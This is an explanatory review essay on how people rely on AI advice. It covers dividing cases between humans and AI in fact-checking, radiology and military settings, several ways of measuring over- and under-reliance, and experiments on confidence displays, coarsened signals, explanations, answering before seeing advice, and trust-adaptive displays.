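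People would have done better by following the AI when it was confident. They failed to do so mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and 16% of the statements they called certainly true were false. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never be less accurate than the AI alone. Automating a decision can therefore save people time, but it can improve accuracy only because people make mistakes like this one.

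The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Someone who sees 70% should do equally well whether the AI's own estimate was always 70%, or was 50% for half the cases and 90% for the others. This assumption is unlikely to hold when the person and the AI use much of the same evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, people's judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's. Radiologists and an AI that look at the same X-ray share much more evidence, so a hospital should test the method's predictions before relying on them.

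The method lets designers estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting new participants. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced GPT-4o's scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave the new model web search. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86.4% of the time on its own. If people made every decision after seeing its score, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Out of 1,000 statements, people would judge 139 and add about 4 correct answers. At 47 seconds per statement, the average in the first stage of the experiment, each extra correct answer would take nearly half an hour of work, compared with about 15 minutes with GPT-4o.

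Even this small benefit is uncertain. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

### Separate roles in radiology

The radiologist's job is a natural candidate for this kind of division, since the AI's predictions in the radiology experiment did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind that experiment, and the physician Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), they propose three arrangements:

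- The AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could use more than one arrangement. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that a trauma centre might have AI review chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors review them first when teaching trainees.

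The radiology paper mainly argues that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. AI output can't mislead a radiologist who interprets the scan before seeing it, or one who never sees it. The experiment supports dividing cases between radiologists and the AI, at least while radiologists keep making the same mistakes. But it didn't test an AI that summarises records or drafts reports, and either could introduce errors of its own. A summary that leaves out an old cancer diagnosis could mislead a radiologist before they have looked at the scan.

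If the clinic let the AI clear scans on its own, it would miss 5 ill patients among the 860 the AI didn't flag. Whether that is acceptable again depends on the harm from a miss and the burden of a check. The clinic would also stop learning about these misses unless it checked some of the cleared patients. If it checked a random 5% of them, or 43 people, it would find about one ill patient every four rounds of screening, so it could take years to notice that the AI had got worse.

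*AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* raises the broader objection that an arrangement built around reading images could overlook radiologists' work advising other doctors and taking part in patients' care. It adds that faster scan reading may increase demand for scans, so automation wouldn't necessarily reduce radiologists' workload. This is a good reason not to count on needing fewer staff, but it doesn't show that separate roles would make diagnoses worse.

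There is little direct evidence either way. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, notes that most studies test algorithms alone, not how radiologists work with them. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. A hospital could also have the radiologist and the AI judge each scan independently and ask a second radiologist to settle disagreements.

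### Criteria set before use

Military commanders may have much less time than a radiologist to decide whether to rely on a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises them to decide in advance when, where and in what context their forces may use AI decision support systems. For example, a commander might authorise a system to estimate when supply trucks travelling on familiar roads will arrive, but not to predict whether the enemy will attack.

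CSET gives several reasons to distinguish between such uses. AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and combat data are scarce. Predictions based on physical laws are more dependable than predictions about what people will do. An enemy may feed the system false information. In an emergency, when commanders are willing to take more risks, an organisation may turn to a system because it is easy to use, without asking whether it suits the situation.

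Setting criteria early gives commanders time to think about the consequences of errors, but those consequences can change. A false alarm that only wakes a unit in peacetime might lead it to fire on civilians in war. CSET also advises commanders to prepare their forces to change the software's settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. It recommends training and certifying operators, recertifying units regularly and recording incidents, so that commanders can learn when their criteria were wrong. CSET based these recommendations on an analysis of how such systems can fail, and doesn't report testing whether units that follow them make better decisions.

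## How well people tell right advice from wrong

If people could tell which recommendations to follow, there would be no need for rules that divide cases between people and a model. Many experiments have tested whether they can, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers count as a mistake.

### Judging decisions by their outcomes

Researchers usually compare each final decision with the right answer. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used these definitions in their simplest form.

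The simplest measure of over-reliance can count mistakes that the advice didn't cause. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is healthy and the screening tool gives the all-clear, but the patient is ill. The doctor's final answer matches the tool's wrong one, so it counts as over-reliance, even though the doctor would have said the same without the tool.

In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that count only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Another 10 of the 22 experiments used these rates.

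The last two experiments used a third scheme, which classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on which of the three schemes is used.

### Comparing people with a rational decision maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that nobody knows when deciding whether the advice is right. If a tool is right in 95% of cases like the current one, a doctor should follow it. If the tool then turns out to be wrong, the doctor was unlucky rather than over-reliant. They therefore compare a person's reliance level (how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree) with that of a rational decision maker who has the same information.

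Suppose the doctor and the screening tool disagree about 100 patients, so exactly one of them is right about each. The tool is right for 80% of the 50 patients with clear scans and 30% of the 50 with blurred scans. The doctor follows the tool for 40 of the clear scans and 30 of the blurred ones, and can't tell within either group when the tool is right.

| | Right on 50 clear scans | Right on 50 blurred scans | Total |
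| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never follow the tool | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Always follow the tool | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| What the doctor did | 34 | 23 | 57 |
| Best possible if following it 70 times | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| Follow it on clear scans only | 40 | 35 | 75 |

The baseline is the better of always and never following the tool, here 55. The benchmark is the rational decision maker's result, 75. The difference of 20 is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues divide the doctor's shortfall into two parts:

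reliance loss = (75 − 67) / 20 = 40%

discrimination loss = (67 − 57) / 20 = 50%

The reliance loss comes from following the tool 70 times when 50 would have been best, and the discrimination loss from following it on the wrong patients. The doctor achieved the remaining 10% of the possible gain. A warning that the tool is less reliable than it seems might reduce the reliance loss, but the discrimination loss will fall only if the doctor learns that blurred scans are the problem.

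A doctor with no losses would still follow the tool on 10 clear scans where it is wrong and overrule it on 15 blurred scans where it is right. Judged by outcomes, a quarter of this doctor's decisions would be reliance errors, even though all of them are rational. A good reliance level doesn't guarantee good decisions. A doctor who followed the tool for a random half of the patients would have the right reliance level but be right about only 50 of the 100 patients, fewer than by always following it.

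### Three experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, from 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was far more accurate than they were. Lai and Tan ranked several ways of presenting the AI's predictions by how accurate people became. Guo and colleagues found that even the rational decision maker could barely have beaten the AI alone, because people's own answers added so little. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing that people working with the AI do better than the AI alone.

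Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by choosing an AI about as accurate as their participants. On questions from the US law school admission test, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not improve results further. The researchers suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so making people more sceptical of the AI in general would hardly have helped.

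In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to give their own answer first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount they relied on the AI closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on it.

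The benchmark is difficult to calculate, though, because a rational decision maker has to know how often the AI is right in similar cases, and when every case is a different text, no two are quite alike. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the decision maker learn from the cases it was deciding, which comes close to telling it the answers. This is the same hindsight they object to in the outcome definition, and it overstates how well anyone could have done. Some of the discrimination loss may therefore be mistakes that nobody could have avoided. As a check, they grouped similar cases, which gives a cautious lower estimate of the benchmark, and reached the same conclusions.

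The outcome measure is simple because researchers need only the right answers and people's choices before and after the advice. They don't have to work out what a rational person could have known. Together, its two rates also show whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts 60% of right advice can tell the difference if they accept only 20% of wrong advice, but not if they accept 60% of that too. The measure is misleading when a study reports only one of the rates or treats every wrong outcome as a failure of judgement.

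### What people do when the AI disagrees

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated both rates from 10 existing datasets, which contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions and endoscopists judged growths in the bowel. Other participants, mostly members of the public, looked for deepfakes, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, classified book and beer reviews as positive or negative, and predicted rearrests. On average the AI was right 77% of the time.

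People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and gave up their own right answer 20% of the time when it was wrong.

In 1,000 cases, the AI would disagree with people about 340 times, and it would be right in about 210 of those cases and wrong in 130. People would miss 139 of the right answers and adopt 26 of the wrong ones, so they would end up right in 175 of the disagreements. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have been right in 210. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from very different tasks. For four of the datasets, the researchers also had to infer the acceptance rates by comparing people who saw the advice with others who didn't.

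People might reject so much right advice because they can't recognise it, or because they are reluctant to change their minds at all. Berger and colleagues separate these explanations using signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

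*d*′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

*c* = −½ × (z(HR) + z(FAR))

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, *d*′, measures discrimination, and is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second, *c*, measures general reluctance to accept advice, and is negative for someone who tends to accept it. With rates of 34% and 20%, *d*′ is 0.43 and *c* is 0.63, so people had some ability to discriminate and a fairly strong tendency to say no.

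The same formulas show what would happen to the 340 disagreements if either number changed.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As observed | 34% | 20% | 175 |
| Twice the discrimination | 42% | 15% | 200 |
| No general reluctance | 59% | 41% | 199 |
| Best possible willingness | 91% | 82% | 215 |

Removing people's reluctance to accept the AI's advice would help as much as doubling their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Because that ability is so weak, the best policy is to accept nearly all of the advice, which is only slightly better than always following the AI.

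The best way to improve people's decisions varies by task. On the hotel reviews, where the AI was 87% accurate and people were 51%, people could have done much better just by accepting more advice. On the book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI was 84%. People were already about as willing to accept advice as they should have been, so to improve a lot they would have needed to get much better at telling right advice from wrong.

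### A second person as tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues propose a method in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if at least two of the three would be right, which has probability

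*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

If everyone is right 80% of the time, this is 90%. For one person with advice, the formula is

*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − *h*) × *a* × HR

which gives 82% with the observed rates of 34% and 20%. To reach 90%, the person would have to do something like accept 80% of right advice and reject 80% of wrong advice.

The advantage was smaller in the real data, because cases that are hard for people tend to be hard for AI too. The tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Overall, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with advice, and it was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

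The extra accuracy required a second person to judge between 20% and 49% of the cases. Berger and colleagues compared the method with one person who receives advice, so some of the gain may come from adding a person rather than from keeping the judgements independent. A comparison with two people who both receive advice would help settle this. The researchers also simulated the method by combining answers that people had already given. In live use, a tiebreaker might behave differently knowing that every case is disputed.

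How well the method works depends heavily on the tiebreaker's skill. When the first person was of average ability, the method beat AI advice by 9.7 points with a tiebreaker from the best third of participants, but did 3.3 points worse than advice with one from the worst third. Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff break the ties, since they would then see only the disputed cases.

The method also did worse than advice in 3 of 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its answers or showed other information about itself. All three involved the fake hotel reviews, where a tiebreaker was little better than chance. By the formula above, the method would be right about 69% of the time on that task, compared with 87% for the AI alone. More generally, where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, the tiebreaker brought accuracy closer to the AI's but didn't necessarily match it.

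In all 10 datasets, the method caught more true cases than people with advice did, but it correctly cleared more negative cases in only five. For a clinic, that is a good tradeoff if missing a case is 10 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, but it may be a bad one if the treatment is dangerous.

### Doctors who followed wrong classifications

Too much trust can still be a problem even if people reject two-thirds of the right advice they disagree with. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians kept following an AI's classifications while evidence against those classifications accumulated.

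In two experiments, 223 physicians treated fictitious patients who had an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

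| | Drug works | Drug doesn't work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

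When the drug worked, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. About 7 of those 13 did not recover but would have with the drug. When the drug was useless, physicians still rated it as moderately effective, and more effective for the patients the AI had labelled as sensitive. In the experiment with the working drug, the researchers measured physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this one was. Neither predicted how often physicians gave the drug.

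The physicians' own decisions made it harder to discover whether the drug worked. Someone who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees only 3 outcomes without the drug, which is too few for a reliable comparison. This is another case of the selective labels problem, but here the physicians could have solved it by leaving more patients untreated in the experiment with the useless drug.

The ratings may exaggerate the mistake. Effectiveness was supposed to mean the difference between recovery with and without the drug, but the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that percentage instead. This can't explain why they rated the drug lower for the other patients, who recovered just as often.

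It was also reasonable to follow the labels at first. Physicians had no other information about the patients, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* acknowledges that they probably assumed it was a validated system, as they would in a hospital. The experiments show that feedback after every patient isn't always enough to correct this trust. They had no comparison group that saw the same labels from a human source, so they don't show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI.

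### Pathologists and overturned judgements

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic task. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under time pressure.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But the researchers report a 7% rate of wrong advice overturning a correct judgement, which they call automation bias. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

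The AI may not have caused some of the reversals. An expert who looks at the same image two weeks later will sometimes give a different estimate anyway, and the experiment had no control group that judged the images twice without advice.

For numerical estimates like these, researchers often measure the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

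If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the expert has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate and given it a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice from others a weight of about 0.3. In a statistical model of the pathologists' final estimates, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as their own first estimate. Its influence was greater when they were under time pressure.

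Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a bias in which people stay too close to a number they have seen. But they note that a weight of 0.5 is generally rational when advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. Since the AI made the experts more accurate, giving it almost equal weight may have been sensible. If so, the overturned judgements came from an approach that helped more often than it hurt, although the experts might have done better by giving the AI less weight on the images where it was wrong.

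### Quiz teams with two AIs

The best results come from quiz players. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed nine teams and competed in trivia matches with a choice of 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

| Answers to these questions | Share right |
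| --- | --- |
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

Judged by outcomes, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right answer from an AI, and abandoned a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. Their final answers were slightly better than picking the best of the team's and the AIs' answers with hindsight (81.2%), because discussion sometimes led to a right answer that neither the team nor the AIs had given before.

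When players gave the AIs' confidence as their reason for choosing an answer, they were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject. Trivia players are well placed to use their knowledge this way, because someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it immediately. Teams also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams chose the right one 27% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end.

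Teams did much worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other AI was right. They failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. I would be slower to call it a bias. Two sources that independently give the same answer to an open question are usually right, because there are so many different ways to be wrong. A rational team would therefore often stay with the majority, and the 64.5% includes only cases in which the majority was wrong. To show a bias, we would also need to know how often teams were right to stay.

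### Why studies find both too much and too little trust

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because some studies report how often people accept wrong advice and others report how often they reject right advice. In the 10 datasets, people rejected 66% of right advice and accepted 20% of wrong advice. A researcher who looked only at the wrong advice would report over-reliance, at a rate well above the pathologists' 7%. People who are poor at telling right advice from wrong will make both kinds of error, and becoming more or less willing to accept advice in general will reduce one and increase the other.

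Whether people rely on an AI too much or too little depends on how accurate it is compared with them. For example, someone who accepts 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice relies on the AI too little if it is right in 62% of their disagreements, because they would do better by always following it. The same person relies on it too much if it is right in only 20% of disagreements, because they are right in 71% of them but would be right in 80% if they ignored the AI. At these acceptance rates, advice does more good than harm only if the AI is right in at least 37% of disagreements.

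The best-known summary of the older research is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate.

Later results mostly fit this pattern. By the rough calculation above, people in the 10 datasets were 3 or 4 points less accurate with advice than the AI was alone, and radiologists who saw an AI's predictions did no better on average. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points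 higher than the physicians without it. The quiz teams are an exception, since they beat AIs that were more accurate than they were. As models improve, people will be the less accurate partner in more tasks, and rejecting good advice should become a more harmful mistake than accepting bad advice.

Whether people answer before seeing the advice also matters, because they tend to defend an answer they have already committed to. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. The physicians with the fictitious patients saw the AI's label before making any judgement, so they had no answer of their own to defend.

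Expertise also helps people tell right advice from wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that experienced physicians stayed as accurate as before when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it noticeably more. The more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. But 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work, so the results may overstate how easily wrong advice sways professionals.

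Experience can protect people from wrong advice only if it is relevant to the case. In the surveys collected by *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, between 64% and 86% of physicians and trainees said that doctors who disagreed with an AI would trust their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. Doctors can do that when they are looking at a familiar kind of scan. The drug experiments used a fictional disease, so the physicians had no experience with it despite their years of practice.

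## Methods for bringing trust into line with reliability

A doctor using the screening tool may overestimate how often its flags are right, be unable to tell which flags to doubt, or know the probability of illness but use the wrong threshold for acting on it. Researchers have tried to correct these problems by changing what people see, when they see it and what they learn afterwards, but a method that corrects one problem may not correct the others.

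### Displayed confidence

Displaying the model's confidence next to each recommendation is the most direct way to show people which ones to doubt. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

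The researchers chose the confidence labels in advance. On 8 puzzles the labels matched the answers, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. On 7 puzzles the labels were reversed, and on the other 5 the label was "medium". (Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels calibrated, but this property is closer to what earlier sections called discrimination.) The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched and by only 2 points when they were reversed.

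People evidently relied on the confidence labels. Those who had started with a wrong answer rejected right advice labeled low-confidence far more often than they accepted it, and people were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice if that advice was labeled high-confidence.

The 20 points don't show what a tool with good confidence scores would achieve overall. Everyone saw both matching and misleading labels from the same AI, and only 8 of its 15 high or low labels matched, so the labels overall were almost useless. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty. But the experiment shows that displaying confidence can make people better or worse at choosing which advice to follow, depending on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

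An AI's confidence score doesn't show how good the person is at the task. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested three ways to use estimates of how likely the person and the AI each were to be right on a case. One was to display both estimates. Overall, the methods reduced people's trust in wrong advice without making them reject more right advice.

Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that exaggerating a model's confidence can improve people's decisions, which makes sense if people otherwise give the advice too little weight. Exaggeration would be a bad idea when a doctor compares the confidence score with a threshold for action.

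### Coarser signals

Showing people less of an AI's output can also help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that the customer had repaid on time or denying one that the customer had not. Some saw no AI output and some saw an AI score for each applicant. Three other groups learned only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

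The 50% cut-off worked best. Specialists who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those who worked without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score.

Showing less information can improve decisions. Suppose a specialist gives the AI too little weight and approves a typical application only if its chance of repayment is above 65%. Correct approvals and correct denials are equally valuable, so the specialist should approve anything above 50%. With exact scores, the specialist wrongly denies everyone between 50% and 65%. If the display instead shows only "above 50%" or "not above 50%", and applicants above 50% have an average chance of 75%, the specialist will approve all of them. This includes those between 50% and 65%, because the coarser signal groups them with applicants the specialist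 would already approve.

If the designer knew what the specialist thought of each application, the best signal for a biased specialist would always have two levels. Designers rarely know this, so Dreyfuss and Hoong derive an approximate rule that sets the cut-off at the action threshold, the point at which a rational person who had only the AI's score would switch from one action to the other. This threshold is 50% for loans with equal payoffs and would be 9% for the clinic. The approximation is good when the cases in which people follow the signal are similar to the rest and moving the cut-off slightly would change few decisions. It can fail for someone who gives the AI very little weight, because even "above 50%" won't persuade them. A higher cut-off would then work better, since "above 70%" is stronger evidence.

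The specialists in this experiment had no useful information that the AI lacked, so their best policy was to follow it every time. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between specialists who saw the exact score and the AI alone, which would still have beaten the best group by about 6 points. The coarser signal helped by bringing people's decisions closer to the AI's, which would be less useful for a doctor who has examined the patient.

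A coarser signal brought no such benefit in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, perhaps because participants had their own information to combine with the score. Like any recommended action, a two-level signal also leaves out the probability, which people need if they weigh the errors differently from the designer.

The right cut-off may differ between people. Dreyfuss and Hoong used specialists' past decisions to estimate the best cut-off for each person, and predicted that switching about 45% of them to a different cut-off would add 2.5 points on average. That figure comes from a statistical model, not from a trial.

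### Explanations and broken-down advice

An explanation is supposed to let people check the reasoning behind a recommendation and reject it when the reasoning is bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 240 people experienced in buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, using photographs, specifications and GPT-5.1's advice.

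All participants saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. Half the participants got written explanations. The researchers picked the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
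| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues' measure of "appropriate reliance" rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because people followed the AI more. They followed more of its right advice but also overrode less of its wrong advice. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell right advice from wrong (*d*′) rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, while their response bias (*c*) moved from −0.31 to −0.56, a large shift towards accepting whatever the AI recommended.

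Accepting more advice helped because the AI was better at the task than the participants. If participants had followed right and wrong advice at these rates but the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the full display would have made them less accurate. Even with the full display, they did 8 points worse than if they had followed the AI every time.

Showing the separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. On those cars, it raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. People seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation. Yet both verdicts came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice, and the researchers had made sure that agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. In a real system, disagreement may well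 be a sign of error, and people could perhaps learn to use it, but these participants never found out which verdicts were right.

Older experiments on explanations had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations didn't improve it further. In the experiment with law school admission questions, explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that people who could see how a model worked were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors, possibly because they paid attention to the model instead of the case.

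An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. Many people barely read explanations, according to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025).

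Explanations should help more when they give people something to check. If a chatbot answers a tax question and quotes the relevant rule, the user can look up the rule. An explanation like "I based this on your income and age" describes the model but gives the user nothing to verify. Breaking a task into steps also gives people more to check. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested this with fact-checking and found that the benefit depended on people making good decisions at the intermediate steps.

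### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another idea is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, in the hope that they will think for themselves. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who first recorded their own findings were less likely to agree with the AI.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, got a different result. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly (73%). People in a pre-study were right about 70% of the time, so neither the person nor the AI was clearly the better judge. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to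 make their own prediction first. Half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

In this task, people accepted wrong predictions more often when they answered first. Explanations raised their reported trust only when they had answered first. The result on wrong predictions depends on only four students, so it may reflect those four more than any general effect of answering first. Still, it is a good reason not to assume the method will work in a new setting.

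*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* found that the timing of advice made no difference to performance in a deepfake detection task. Studies described by INSEAD found that teams made better decisions when they got advice early, because they adopted it more readily. But these teams also put less effort into understanding the problem together, and they did worse when the algorithm was poor.

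These results are less contradictory than they look. Showing advice early makes people follow it more, which helps if the advice is better than their own judgement. If it is worse, anything that makes people hold on to their own answers will help. The reanalysis of the rearrest experiment also suggests that answering first mainly changes how much people rely on the AI. Answering first also usefully leaves a record of what the person would have done without the advice.

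### Adapting to the user's trust

Most of these methods treat everyone the same, even though some people trust the AI too much and others too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adjusted the display to each person's current level of trust. Participants answered 30 questions with help from a simulated AI. After each one, they saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written lists of symptoms.

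Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

One method adapted the AI's explanations to each person's trust. When trust was below 5, the AI added an argument for its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons its answer might be wrong. People with low trust then rejected correct advice less often, and people with high trust accepted wrong advice less often. Showing the same arguments regardless of trust generally worked less well, and always showing supporting arguments made doctors less accurate.

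The paper's headline result is "up to 38% reduction in inappropriate reliance", which is the share of right advice people rejected plus the share of wrong advice they accepted. The 38% comes from the supporting arguments in the best of three settings, and covers only cases where people had low trust and had initially disagreed with the AI. The paper doesn't make clear whether the fall is relative or in percentage points, and the difference can be large. In a later test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, the sum fell from 83.5% to 68.2% at moments of low or high trust, a fall of 15.3 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms.

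The two rates add up to 100% for someone who accepts all advice, rejects all of it or decides by flipping a coin. The sum falls below 100% only when people accept right advice more often than wrong advice. The fall in the Llama test therefore suggests that people got better at telling the two apart, and their accuracy in these cases rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

A 10-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. Showing people with low trust the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice didn't help. The message was also untrue, since the simulated AI did no extra thinking. The benefit of the pause suggests that some of the effect of the counter-arguments could come from the time people spent reading them.

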